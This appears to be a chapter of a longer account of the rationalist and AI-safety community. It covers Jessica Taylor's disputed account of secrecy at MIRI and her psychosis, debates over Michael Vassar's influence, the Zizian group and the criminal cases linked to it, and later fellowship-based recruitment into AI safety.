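When Taylor finished her master's degree at Stanford, Google offered her a job in machine-learning research and MIRI offered her a lower-paid one in AI alignment. She chose MIRI because alignment seemed much more important, and because she would be working with clever, ambitious people who tried to live by the Sequences.

Taylor had already reached some of the Sequences' conclusions on her own. One concerned Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The open box holds a small sum, and the closed box holds a fortune, but only if the predictor foresaw that the player would leave the open one. Taylor and Yudkowsky both think a rational player takes just the closed box, though many philosophers disagree. MIRI had little need to ask candidates like Taylor what they believed, because people who already thought this way were the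 most likely to want the job. She was also able, and considers her work on logical induction and reflective oracles some of her best research.

Some people were already calling MIRI a cult when Taylor arrived in 2015. She saw nothing wrong with an unusual set of beliefs if they were reasonable, and thought a rare kind of research had sometimes mattered enormously. Despite what followed, she wrote, "I'm not sad that I went to work at MIRI instead of Google". She had no reason to think that Google or a university would have been better for her career or her intellectual well-being. From what she had read and heard, ordinary companies often damage their employees too. This makes her account hard to dismiss as a grudge, though it doesn't make her memory of particular conversations more reliable.

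### Shorter timelines and more secrecy

In Taylor's account, the trouble began in 2017 with a change in AI timelines, or estimates of when human-level or stronger AI will arrive. At a conference in Asilomar, California, early that year, another attendee mentioned a "short timelines bug" that was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years, and the leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner.

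Taylor doubted that AI timelines were short, and says people put a lot of effort into changing her mind. Someone in the community told her that if she disagreed, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing. AI has since advanced so fast that short timelines no longer seem far-fetched, but deference to Yudkowsky would still have been a bad reason to believe in them.

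MIRI also became much more secretive. Taylor says its researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project would have to admit to having one. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

Nate Soares, who was Taylor's manager, remembers the rule differently. In a comment on *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), her second essay about MIRI, he wrote that several researchers had wanted to keep some of their work private. The staff then had to decide whether privacy should cover only results, or also the direction of the research and the researchers' names. Soares says that at one meeting he tried to get everyone back to work by telling them to come to him if they had trouble. In his view, MIRI had changed only the default, and anyone could still publish with his full support. Taylor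 replied that even if the idea came from other researchers, she remembered hearing it at a meeting as a policy from above. She said she had complained about it and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards.

Taylor and Soares could be describing the same events. A researcher who was afraid of exposing a colleague's secret could easily have understood Soares's offer of help as an instruction to ask nobody else. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, found this the most concerning part of Taylor's story. She accepted that MIRI might need some secrets, but thought it very extreme to send people through an executive because even a project's existence was too dangerous to mention. Another reader pointed out that government and military contractors work under similar restrictions all the time. Those contractors have detailed written guidelines, though, whereas Taylor and Soares disagreed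 four years later about what MIRI's rule had been.

People also discouraged Taylor from publishing a blog post estimating when human-level AI would arrive, saying that a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner. She says others told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

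According to Taylor, people around her also believed that hardly anyone else could prevent the disaster. She said MIRI's task was to complete a theory of Friendly AI before the rest of the world combined could build human-level AI, which MIRI's leaders expected in less than 20 years. They thought MIRI could do it largely because its people were "actually trying". Several people told her that the world would have had no real chance without Yudkowsky. Over time she became convinced that nobody else was up to the problem and that solving it was uniquely her job.

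Taylor argues that when people believe their work is rare and important, their group can become insular, because its members stop learning from anyone else and care too much about a few special people. She does not object to the belief itself, which she holds about her own work. As an example, she reports Anna Salamon saying that Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become one of its critics, was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood her to mean that the community would lose motivation if people did not agree on who their leader was. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias, since Vassar was lowering people's opinions selectively. On either reading, Salamon, who had influence over careers at MIRI, was concerned about what a researcher privately thought of its founder.

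### The breakdown and Taylor's explanation

Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. That autumn she took a psychedelic drug as part of an attempt to fix several deep psychological problems at once. She then lost three nights of sleep and began to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week, after which she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house. She was severely depressed for months afterwards and had not fully recovered by 2021.

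During her psychosis, Taylor had intense scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of being morally bad or of causing harm. She believed that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed significant parts of the world with demonic powers. For days she lay still because she was afraid that moving would hurt the people around her.

Taylor traced these beliefs to her job. For more than a year, people had encouraged her to take seriously the idea that "writing blog posts about AI forecasting could destroy the world". She reasoned that if so small an act could do that, perhaps a thought could too. She suggested it was unsurprising that she came to believe she could destroy everything through "subtle mental movements" that manipulated people.

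This explains the content of the delusion better than it explains the illness. People with psychosis often have delusions about things that already preoccupied them, so someone who had spent two years on AI risk might have imagined destroying the world regardless of what made her ill. The break also came three or four months after she left MIRI, and psychedelics and lack of sleep can each cause psychosis on their own. But these immediate causes don't rule out an earlier one. She took the drug to deal with problems she already had, and says she had most of the symptoms on Curzi's list of cult after-effects before the break. If her work had contributed to those problems, it would have been one of the reasons she took the drug.

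In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor put more weight on secrecy. An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread. She had to think about frightening possibilities at work, including an AI that tortured enormous numbers of people, but she said the main problem was that she mostly couldn't talk about them. The information she needed to judge whether the secrecy was justified was also secret. The best example she could recall of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health in this respect was their referring her to Salamon, who could teach her to cope with keeping secrets. Taylor did not go, because she doubted that Salamon would put her interests first.

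This part of her argument does not depend on what caused the psychosis. People frightened by an idea can usually ask a colleague or friend whether the fear makes sense, and they most need to when the idea is about the end of the world. A rule that makes them hesitate to ask is likely to do some harm even if nobody becomes psychotic.

In her first essay, Taylor counted at least three more people from the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR who had spent time in psychiatric institutions. At least one had worked at MIRI for a significant time, and at least one had worked with it for a shorter time. She acknowledged that such cases were hard to attribute to the organisations, because not everyone involved was an employee and CFAR invited different people to different events, whereas outsiders could tell who was a member of Leverage.

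Taylor was less careful when she inferred that Leverage had handled strange beliefs better than MIRI. She reasoned that Leverage's members could discuss demons and mental influence fairly openly, while people around MIRI risked being called crazy. But Leverage's members frightened each other badly in 2018 by taking such ideas seriously together, and some still have symptoms. Talking openly about a fear helps when someone in the conversation is free to say that it is unfounded. By Taylor's account, she had no one like that at MIRI, and people at Leverage who doubted that the objects were contagious could lose their friends.

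### Scott Alexander's reply and correction

The most influential reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers. He wrote that Taylor had left out her important connection to a group around Vassar. As Alexander described it, the group's members believed that ordinary society was hopelessly corrupt and that people had to "jailbreak" themselves from it, which they did through tough conversations and sometimes large amounts of psychedelics. Vassar thought MIRI and CFAR were as corrupt as everyone else. Alexander said that Vassar had made people connected with the two organizations paranoid and persuaded them to take drugs, that some became psychotic, and that the group discouraged them from getting treatment.

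Alexander thought most, and perhaps all, of the people in Taylor's account had been involved with Vassar or with a small group around a blogger called Ziz. If so, the main connection with MIRI and CFAR was that Vassar found his followers among their friends. Alexander admitted he did not have hard evidence for all of this. He also said he was on good terms with Vassar, did not think Vassar caused psychosis on purpose, and did not want people to ostracise him except perhaps in settings with especially vulnerable people.

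After speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with this assessment, Alexander added a correction to his comment. The two agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one broad part of the rationalist social network. They also agreed that Vassar had influenced some people there, though he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others then spread. Vassar denied this and promised a fuller explanation.

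Alexander first described a leader who drove people to paranoia and drugs. His correction reduced this to a suspicion that some of that leader's ideas had reached vulnerable people through others, but many readers probably remembered the first version better.

Taylor reported that her essay had a score above 200 before Alexander commented, and that by the time she published *Occupational Infohazards* in December, the essay's score had fallen to 61 and his comment's score was 382. She concluded that readers felt he had discredited her. By her account, Yudkowsky and others thought that leaving out Vassar's role made the essay misleading.

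These scores measure approval only roughly. Some votes on LessWrong count for more than others, and no one can tell how many people voted for Alexander's comment before he corrected it. Other critics had replied to Taylor by then too. Still, her score had dropped by at least 139 points, so a large part of the audience had turned against the essay. LessWrong's staff thought threads like this one tended to go badly under the usual voting system. With Taylor's permission, they used her second essay to test a new system, in which readers voted separately on whether a comment was worth having and whether they agreed with it. One reader objected to running an experiment on an essay about suicide and psychosis.

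### How much influence can one person have?

Taylor replied that Alexander's explanation resembled the thinking at Leverage. Rationalists had congratulated themselves on not being like Leverage, whose members thought people could pass harmful mental objects to each other and cut off friends for that reason. Taylor said many of the same rationalists now believed Vassar could make people psychotic by talking to them, or even to someone who then talked to them, and some wanted to keep him away from his friends.

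Taylor argued that if one person's mental influence on another is usually weak, the case against Vassar has little merit. But if that influence can be strong enough to cause psychosis, she argued, then Leverage was studying something real, however badly, and the community should investigate it too.

Alexander conceded that this was "very awkward". He would have preferred to assume that adults can reason their way out of a bad group, but said that anyone who believes in cults already accepts that they sometimes can't. He saw a difference of degree between believing in cults and holding séances to call on demonic energies. Another reader suggested that perhaps one person in 10,000 has an unusually bad effect on others, so people could reasonably worry about Vassar without worrying about everybody. Taylor replied that there must then be a reason those few are so influential, and that some of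 the bodyworkers at Leverage might be among them.

Her argument is strong against anyone who attributes mysterious powers to Vassar, but much weaker against ordinary explanations of how he might have done harm. One commenter remembered that people in his circle often brought up how bad involuntary commitment was. Someone who had absorbed this would distrust psychiatrists, and friends who wanted to call one, just when they needed them. Another commenter noticed that many rationalists thought of themselves as good people because they worked on alignment or effective altruism. Vassar argued persuasively that much of this work was not what people claimed it was, so someone he convinced might conclude that they themselves were evil. Neither explanation requires a mental object, and both could apply to people who heard the ideas second-hand.

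The same mechanism could apply to MIRI. If an argument can hurt someone because their self-respect depends on its conclusion, the argument that a careless blog post might help to end the world could do so too. Alexander's explanation does little to clear MIRI, even if he was right about Vassar.

### The evidence on Vassar

In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor went through Alexander's claims one at a time. She wrote that she had been taking psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, partly because other friends had suggested it. One friend, who taught at CFAR events but wasn't on its staff, had told her that CFAR couldn't legally recommend a particular drug, "but...". She already felt that people around her were behaving harmfully, and was relieved that Vassar and others would discuss it. Vassar spoke to her for less than an hour while she was ill, and took part in the discussions in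 which her friends decided to send her to a psychiatric institution.

Taylor did say that a medication Vassar suggested to help her sleep made her psychosis worse. She thought he might have predicted this if he had considered it more carefully, but called the suggestion a reasonable guess at the time.

Two other people who had been psychotic and had talked with Vassar a lot said publicly that he was not its main cause. One said Vassar had chided her for using drugs too casually. The other said Vassar had recommended drugs, which this person always refused. In October 2017 Vassar sent the second person a message about Taylor's breakdown, saying "We really don't want this happening so frequently." Someone who regarded psychosis as a success would be unlikely to write that. A third person said that Vassar had been central to his delusions but was only a "mid sized part" of a much larger story,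 and that the two had rarely spoken.

Alexander did not accept all of this. He told the second person that joining Vassar's circle had been harmful, and said he had written to its members in 2019 to ask them to leave this person alone for a while. People who have been psychotic are not always the best judges of what made them ill, but Alexander cannot easily rely on this objection, because it applies equally to the people whose accounts support him.

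Vassar might also have been near so many breakdowns because he sought out people who were likely to have them. One commenter had seen him get involved in a fair number of similar crises that did not end in disaster and that nobody heard about. Friends who step in during a crisis are blamed when things go wrong, and most people protect themselves by staying away. This could explain some of the association, but it does not show that he was harmless, since someone drawn to vulnerable people can do them more damage than most people can.

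Taylor guessed, with great uncertainty, that Soares and Yudkowsky had each contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had, but she thought the situation mattered so much that dividing responsibility among individuals made little sense. She also knew of two former MIRI employees who had become psychotic between 2017 and 2021 without talking much with Vassar or Ziz. If she was right, Alexander's explanation could not cover every case, though this would not show that MIRI caused either person's psychosis.

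### What Soares remembered

Soares first replied briefly to Taylor's October essay. He believed she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but felt she had misunderstood him. She had written, for instance, that he often spoke of a plan in which an AI would design the nanotechnology needed to copy a human mind into a computer, so that a small group could take over the world. He said this was only his best concrete idea at the time, that he had no great confidence in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor linked to his clarification in her essay. He worried that a former employer's public reply to criticism might deter others from speaking, and he asked Taylor whether she objected before he wrote his longer reply in December.

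That reply dealt with several more conversations.

| Subject | Taylor's account | Soares's account |
|---|---|---|
| How to build human-level AI | He said the pieces probably existed already and encouraged her to work out how to combine them | He made an exasperated remark in an argument about timelines, and never thought she could produce a working design |
| Futures worse than extinction | He talked about "hellscapes" that a nearly aligned AI might create | He mentioned them rarely, mostly when others brought them up, and thought them unlikely |
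| Vassar | He was unhappy that Vassar was distracting his employees | He might have said he had little intellectual respect for Vassar, but never told anyone not to talk to somebody |
| DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory | He said its researchers could not be persuaded to stop, so MIRI should compete with them | He supported talking to them, but expected persuasion to take too long |

The first disagreement was about what Soares had expected of Taylor. She had thought he expected her to discover something extraordinarily dangerous, without hints, by thinking about it. Soares said he had meant that nobody could be confident human-level AI was far away, because the missing ideas might already be in print. He also recommended that researchers try to outline a program for Friendly AI every six months or so. He expected them to fail, and hoped they would see exactly where they were confused. Taylor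 might have conflated this exercise with his remark about the missing ideas. She amended her essay to include his explanation but still thought her interpretation had been reasonable, because a design that did not work would not have been evidence that the pieces already existed.

She also amended what she had written about DeepMind and Vassar. She had heard the complaint about Vassar second-hand, perhaps from Vassar himself, and no longer had strong reason to think Soares had made it. She stood by what she had written about hellscapes, because she remembered Soares drawing a graph on which an AI close to human values, but not close enough, led to a worse future than one that missed them completely.

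Soares accepted that Taylor had felt coerced, and said he had noticed the pressure at the time. He remembered telling her at least twice that she was free to disagree with him and should develop her own views. But he was her manager, she was struggling at work, and he said he would eventually have dismissed her if her research had not improved. An employee in that position may find it hard to believe she can safely disagree, even if her manager sincerely tells her so.

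He made two concessions that support parts of her account. He had spoken bluntly about catastrophe in private because he disliked the pressure to sound respectable. He had since learned that such talk might trigger psychosis in people prone to it, which he thought was a much better reason for restraint than respectability. He also admitted that he should not have published an official statement about OpenAI that was more positive than he felt. When Taylor objected to the statement in 2017, he defended the word "excited" by arguing that an adventure film is exciting even when the plot is about to take a bad turn. In 2021 he credited her with seeing the mistake early.

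### Other staff and critics

Salamon welcomed Taylor's first essay and initially wrote that it spoke for her. Colleagues objected that this made CFAR sound as bad as Leverage. Adam Scholl said that, as far as he knew, no leader of MIRI or CFAR had ever slept with a subordinate, and neither organisation had made its staff promise not to criticise it. Salamon agreed that she had misled people, and said an ordinary American who could watch both would find life on Leverage's psychology teams in 2018 and 2019 far more horrifying than life at CFAR. Salamon still valued the essay because she thought Taylor was describing patterns found in many workplaces, which Salamon had resisted seeing for most of the previous six years.

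Taylor's second essay met harsher criticism. One reader complained that she repeatedly presented her own inferences as events. A MIRI employee who had never worked with her objected to the phrase "I was coerced" because it left out who had coerced her and how. The employee's strongest example was Taylor's use of a rumour, which she had heard from a Google employee, that researchers at MIRI's predecessor had once discussed assassinating people who came close to building dangerous AI. While she was unwell, Taylor had imagined a MIRI executive killing her, and in the essay she partly justified this fear with the rumour. She said that she had never heard such a discussion herself, but the MIRI employee pointed out that a paragraph later she wrote as though the discussions had certainly taken place.

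Readers also disputed her claim that people had covered up the circumstances of two suicides in the community by treating them as infohazards. The first critic thought ordinary reticence was enough to explain the silence, since people seldom discuss the suicide of someone they did not know. Taylor answered that people can hide something without planning to, if they all direct their attention elsewhere. That may be true, but such concealment is very hard to distinguish from ordinary reticence.

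The criticisms are good reason to be cautious about Taylor's summaries of what other people said, but less reason to doubt what she reported about herself. She changed the essay in many places when critics corrected her, and Soares, who disputed much of what she wrote about him, did not think she was lying.

Nobody in this argument denies that MIRI became more secretive in 2017 or that Taylor fell seriously ill after leaving. She, Alexander and Vassar all accept that several people in the same part of the community became psychotic at about that time, but they disagree about why. Taylor mostly blames her work and the people around it, Alexander suspected Vassar's ideas, and Vassar denies responsibility. More testimony would probably not settle what made Taylor ill, because the drug, the lack of sleep, the job and the friends all affected her within a few months. Investigators could learn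 more from the whole cluster if they knew who had fallen ill, where each person had worked and how the total compared with the base rate.

In a comment on *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, a person who had recruited for AI safety at CFAR described trying to keep track of cases of psychosis. They spent more than 200 hours on these cases, partly organising people to look after those who urgently needed it. The community was relying on a volunteer who had another job and was involved in its quarrels. This person mostly stopped around 2018, partly because Vassar seemed to have declared "memetic war" on them and partly because some effective altruists criticised CFAR.

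### The allegations of 2026

In April 2026 a writer called plex revived the dispute over Vassar in *Evil is bad, actually*. Plex accuses Vassar of threatening and psychologically destabilising people who oppose him, and believes that Vassar and an associate contributed to at least one suicide and several psychoses. Plex also says that Vassar had recently done severe psychological damage to a friend, who asked not to be named, but admits not knowing exactly what happened.

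The most direct evidence is plex's own story. In 2017 plex raised concerns about Vassar's circle, first with Vassar and then with others, and a senior member of the community warned that opposing Vassar tended to go badly. Plex later had a psychotic break, and now believes that somebody in a Berkeley group house secretly gave them LSD. Plex suspects Vassar's associate, not Vassar. The post also quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that Vassar and others tried to pressure him by having several people yell at him, and that he found it funny.

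Much of the rest is second-hand or anonymous. The author warns that many of the sources "ended up looking kinda insane" and attributes this to a deliberate strategy of discrediting witnesses. That could be true of some of them, but accepting this explanation for all of them would mean treating a witness's unreliability as evidence for the accusation.

In the LessWrong discussion of the post, several readers asked what Vassar had actually done, and one wondered why the author gave fragments of other people's experiences instead of a fuller account of their own. Another repeated that Vassar was known to seek out people already in crisis. Others replied that survivors should not have to produce perfect evidence before anyone listens to them. One person who had lived with the associate for a few months found it somewhat destabilising, but said that people calling her a dangerous cult leader had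 not helped. This person said calm, ordinary descriptions of bad behaviour would have been better for their mental health.

The post adds a first-person report of another psychosis in the circle around 2017, by someone who blames Vassar's group. This makes Alexander's suspicion somewhat more plausible in general, but the post contains no new evidence about Taylor. It also does not contradict the people who said in 2021 that Vassar was not the main cause of their illness.

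The discussion also clarified how the community had dealt with Vassar. A community centre in Berkeley banned him in late 2018 or early 2019, for reasons Alexander described as somewhat unrelated to the psychoses. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, has not invited him to its own events since about 2021. But it lets groups that rent its Berkeley venue decide whom to admit, and one reader had met him at a party there in 2025. Another reader objected that newcomers who saw him at the venue would not know that renters choose their own guests, and might take him for a member of the community in good standing.

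## The Zizians and others drawn in but not employed

Unlike Taylor, who had a job at MIRI, other people read the same essays, moved to the Bay Area to help and found no paid work in AI safety. Jack LaSota, a computer engineer who writes as Ziz, arrived in 2016 hoping to join the field and later fell out bitterly with CFAR and MIRI. Outsiders call the small group that formed around her the Zizians. News organisations link the group to six deaths since 2022. Prosecutors have charged five people over those deaths, and LaSota is not among them. Her lawyers say that she rejects the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

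### More recruits than jobs

MIRI's writing could inspire any number of readers, but its budget and its senior staff's time limited how many it could hire. It took 36 people into its summer programmes in 2018 and hired about five engineers over the following year. These figures suggest that MIRI could involve far more people than it could employ. They don't give a success rate, because many of the 36 were not applying to be engineers and many hopeful readers never reached a programme.

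Suppose MIRI had met its candidates at six twenty-person workshops a year and hired five of the 120 people who came. The other 115 would have gone home without a job. If the message had been twice as persuasive, 240 people would have come and 235 would not have been hired, because better essays would not have funded more positions. Over five years at the original rate, MIRI would have hired 25 people, and another 575 would have wanted a job there and not got one.

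Many of the 575 would do fine. Some would join another lab, and others would donate part of an ordinary salary to the cause, as Nevin Freeman did after his fellowship.

Rejection could mean more here than in most professions. An accountant rejected by one firm can apply to another, and has no reason to doubt that her life is worthwhile. These recruits believed that AI might end humanity and that very few people were trying to prevent it, so those who were rejected may have felt shut out of the only work that mattered. If their friends all lived in the same city, they may have stayed and spent their time with others who had been rejected. People in such a group still believe there is an emergency, but they have no manager, deadlines or criticism from colleagues to test their ideas.

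### Ziz's break with CFAR and MIRI

The journalist Max Read traced Ziz's history in his newsletter in January 2025. She graduated from the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2013, moved to the Bay Area, went to workshops and lectures, and became well known around CFAR and MIRI. By Read's account, a senior person at CFAR then told her she was probably "net negative" for the effort to do something about AI. He doesn't describe either organisation refusing a formal application from her.

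By 2019 she had turned against both. On her blog she endorsed an anonymous website's accusations of grave misconduct at MIRI, which Read mentions without vouching for. She was also developing her own philosophy. She held that any being with the potential for sentience should have the rights of a person, and that eating meat was therefore an atrocity on an enormous scale. She thought that the two halves of the brain were separate people, and that most people were neutral or evil. According to a partly sympathetic blogger whom Read quotes, Ziz believed that one person in 20 had one good hemisphere and one in 400 had two.

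In 2018 she and some friends tried to put half of the brain to sleep at a time, to give each half its own awareness. One friend allegedly died by suicide during these experiments. The rationalist habit of trying out techniques on one's own mind had spread to people working without any organisation, so they lacked even CFAR's imperfect safeguards, such as its training for workshop mentors.

In November 2019 Ziz and three associates in Guy Fawkes masks blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion. Someone called the police, who sent a SWAT team and arrested all four. In their pamphlet, the protesters attacked Yudkowsky for offering only two futures, extinction and utopia, and asked what would stop a powerful AI from being unjust. They also mocked MIRI's claim to be aligning the technology and declared that they themselves were the "seed of morality."

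The four later sued Sonoma County, alleging that it violated their civil rights. Someone in the community set up a website warning people away from Ziz. Ziz and another of the four skipped bail in 2021, and the group's lawyer later told the court that Ziz had apparently died in a boating accident.

### A policy of never giving in

Ziz's critics often point to her reading of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed to handle cases like Newcomb's problem. Under the theory, an agent chooses as if deciding what its reasoning will produce wherever anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, this favours taking only the closed box. It can also favour refusing to pay a blackmailer. A blackmailer who can tell in advance that a victim will never pay gains nothing from threatening her and may leave her alone.

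Ziz's critics say she extended this to conflict in general, arguing that giving in to any coercion invites more of it, so a person should resist whatever they might lose in the present fight.

How well a policy of never giving in works depends heavily on the opponent. Suppose you lose 1 by giving in to a demand and 100 by fighting it. If you never give in, you lose 100 when the policy fails to deter a demand and nothing when it succeeds, so it does better than always giving in only if it deters more than 99% of demands. A blackmailer who reads people very well might be deterred that reliably. But landlords who are owed rent and officers with eviction orders don't choose whom to confront by predicting who will yield, so a tenant's secret resolve hardly deters them, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't support fighting them.

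This might help explain why members of the group would escalate a dispute. But it is an interpretation of blog posts, and connecting it to a killing would require evidence about what each defendant was thinking.

### The six deaths

In 2022 several of Ziz's associates were living on land in Vallejo, California, that belonged to Curtis Lind, who was about 80 and was trying to evict them. That November, a few days before the eviction, one of them stabbed him through the chest with a sword, according to Read. Lind shot two people, one of whom died. Ziz was also at the scene, alive. Courthouse News reported that prosecutors charged two surviving associates with attempted murder and with the murder of their companion, on the theory that they were responsible for her death even though Lind shot her. Their lawyers declined to comment.

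Richard and Rita Zajko were shot dead in their Pennsylvania home on New Year's Eve. Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle, a friend of Ziz, in June 2026. In WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*, the district attorney says he has no "smoking gun" and relies on many smaller pieces of evidence, including shell casings from her garden in Vermont that match those at the house. He also says she did not act alone. Zajko denies killing her parents. Her court filings suggest that her father might have shot her mother and then himself, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

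Lind recovered and was due to testify about the attack on him. On 17 January 2025 someone stabbed him to death outside his property. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) reports that prosecutors allege Maximilian Snyder, a 22-year-old computer scientist, lay in wait for Lind in order to stop him testifying. Sarah Hopkins reported that Snyder pleaded not guilty that March.

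Three days after Lind's death, Border Patrol agents stopped a car in Vermont. The government accuses the driver, Teresa Youngblut, of opening fire. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) reports that Agent David Maland died and that another agent shot Youngblut and killed her companion. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder. Prosecutors accuse Zajko of lying to a dealer to buy the gun that killed Maland. Zajko says the authorities are framing Youngblut.

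Read's count of "at least six murders" includes the deaths of two members of the group, one shot by a man under attack and the other by a federal agent. The other four dead were Lind, the Zajkos and Maland.

Seven members were in jail in February 2026, and none of the cases had gone to trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Keays (2026) reported in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that in September the judge in the Vermont case complained about how long the government was taking to share its evidence and said she would supervise the process herself.

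Police found LaSota in February 2025 living in a box truck on private land in Maryland, along with Zajko and Daniel Blank. The state charged all three with trespassing, gun and drug offences. Federal prosecutors separately charged LaSota with possessing guns while a fugitive. According to *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), she has pleaded not guilty and faces up to 15 years in prison, though her lawyer at the time estimated a likely sentence of 15 to 21 months. In November 2026 she won permission to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). On 24 November the judge refused to release her, calling her a flight risk and a danger, according to Andy Ngo, a writer openly hostile to the group who quoted the order.

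| Defendant | Main charges | Latest reported stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and Leatham, former tenants | Attempted murder of Lind; murder of their companion | In jail awaiting trial, February 2026 | The Independent |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind | In jail awaiting trial, February 2026 | The Independent |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents, burglary and conspiracy | Charged June 2026 | WTOP News |
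| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland, with a possible death sentence | Next hearing set for 23 November 2026 | Keays |
| Jack "Ziz" LaSota | Possessing guns while a fugitive | In custody before trial, November 2026 | Ngo |
| Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences | Case suspended; free, November 2026 | Ngo |

### Whether the case belongs to the record of recruitment

Ziz is the kind of person the recruitment message was meant to reach. She had technical training, took the argument about AI seriously and moved to California because of it. Her early associates shared that background. The 2019 pamphlet also kept most of MIRI's account, in which the morality of whoever shapes AI will decide the future, and changed only who could be trusted to shape it. Like people around MIRI before them, the protesters apparently believed that hardly anyone else could prevent disaster.

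Read goes further and argues that the rationalist programme produces people who are easy to draw into cults. LessWrong's ideal reader, by the site's own description, changes their mind in response to a good argument and isn't afraid of weird conclusions. To Read, this describes someone who is unsure of themselves, eager for company and "endlessly persuadable by sophistry". He says rationalists have trained themselves out of the useful ability to reject an argument because it sounds nuts.

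He has identified a real weakness. A person who feels obliged to accept any argument they can't refute will end up believing whoever argues best, and failing to find a flaw at once is weak evidence that there isn't one. But his theory predicts too many cases. Many people have read LessWrong and liked its description of them, and very few ended up near anything like this group.

The more people a message attracts, the more likely it is to attract someone dangerous, even if it makes nobody worse. If one reader in a thousand is capable of leading others into something dangerous, whatever they read, a message that attracts 100 people has about a 10% chance of attracting such a person, and one that attracts 5,000 is almost certain to. Universities, churches and political parties have the same problem. One violent group is therefore weak evidence of what the message did to its typical reader.

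The group was also hostile to the organisations that had attracted its founder. It blockaded a CFAR event, and members of the community were warning others about it years before most of the deaths. Its views on animals and brain hemispheres were Ziz's own. Prosecutors allege motives that have little to do with AI. They say Snyder killed Lind to silence a witness, and they describe Zajko as estranged from her parents.

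The lack of a job in AI safety also doesn't explain everyone who joined. Youngblut was a student. Her companion had worked as a trader and programmer for well-known financial firms, and Snyder had trained at Oxford. People with those prospects were not stuck in the Bay Area because they couldn't find work. Disappointment may explain why Ziz broke with CFAR, but something else must explain why her later followers joined her, such as her ideas, her personality or the company of people who felt as they did.

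The case is worth including because it shows what the recruitment message could lead to after the recruiters had lost control of it. It is poor evidence that attending a CFAR workshop makes anyone violent, and it adds almost nothing to Taylor's or Curzi's accounts of working inside these organisations.

### What recruiters owe the people they turn away

Most employers owe a rejected applicant fair treatment and a prompt answer. CFAR and MIRI had reason to do more, because they had helped create the ambitions of the people they turned down. They told people that AI safety work might decide humanity's future, and few other employers offered such work. At some workshops, they also asked candidates to talk about their private feelings in front of the recruiter.

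Several of their critics' proposals would have required few resources. Brennan wants newcomers to have realistic expectations about finding a job. In 2016 a reader suggested splitting CFAR, which would have let people learn to reason without being assessed as recruits for a cause. Another remedy, suggested by Viktoriya's unanswered application, is to give every candidate a decision by a fixed date, so that people waiting in an expensive city know when to stop.

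Defenders can answer that the organisations were fairly honest with applicants. MIRI warned them about the terms, and Salamon counted it as a success when someone decided against working in AI safety. That is the right attitude for a recruiter, but it works only if the candidate can also see the decision as a success. This is difficult for someone who has just learned that nothing else matters as much.

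The "net negative" remark is harder to judge. If staff believed that Ziz would damage the work, they were entitled to keep her out, and deceiving her about the reason would have been wrong. But no one can know the total effect of another person's life on the future of AI, and she had no way to disprove such a verdict. Staff could have told her which behaviour worried them and which events she could no longer attend. This would have been just as honest, and she could have disputed it or acted on it.

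That duty could not extend to supervising former attendees for years. CFAR had no authority over Ziz after 2019, and she had every reason to refuse its help. By then its stronger obligation was to the people she might meet, which is the argument for public warnings like the website. Warnings also do harm by leaving a group's members with fewer friends outside it. A newcomer who has already joined may take the warning as proof that the outside world is hostile, so it needs to name someone they can call if they want to leave.

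## Training programmes for AI safety researchers after 2021

In 2026 someone who wanted to work on AI safety could apply to a fellowship that published its dates, tests and pay, without knowing anybody in Berkeley. MIRI never gave Viktoriya a date or a final answer, whereas MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) told applicants for its January 2027 cohort to expect final offers by mid-November.

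The newer programmes are a useful comparison because they recruit for the same field, often in the same city, but choose among strangers. If they also end up with people who share one outlook, workshops and friendship can't fully explain why recruitment produces such uniformity.

### The Lightcone offices

The older way of bringing people together expanded once more in August 2021, when Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, opened offices in Berkeley for people working on existential risk, effective altruism or rationalist projects. According to *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, some 500 to 600 people used the offices at some point, including guests and people who came for parties. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

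Lightcone's staff said in that discussion that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided most of their funding. In 2022 they also received a lot from the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business until the business went bankrupt. Jaan Tallinn, who had backed both MIRI and Leverage, lent the money for a Berkeley hotel.

Early in 2023 Lightcone announced that it would close the offices by the end of March instead of moving them to the hotel as it had planned. According to the announcement, which its staff reposted in *Open and welcome thread February 2023* (2023), it chose a "clean break" to step back and renegotiate its relationship to the wider community.

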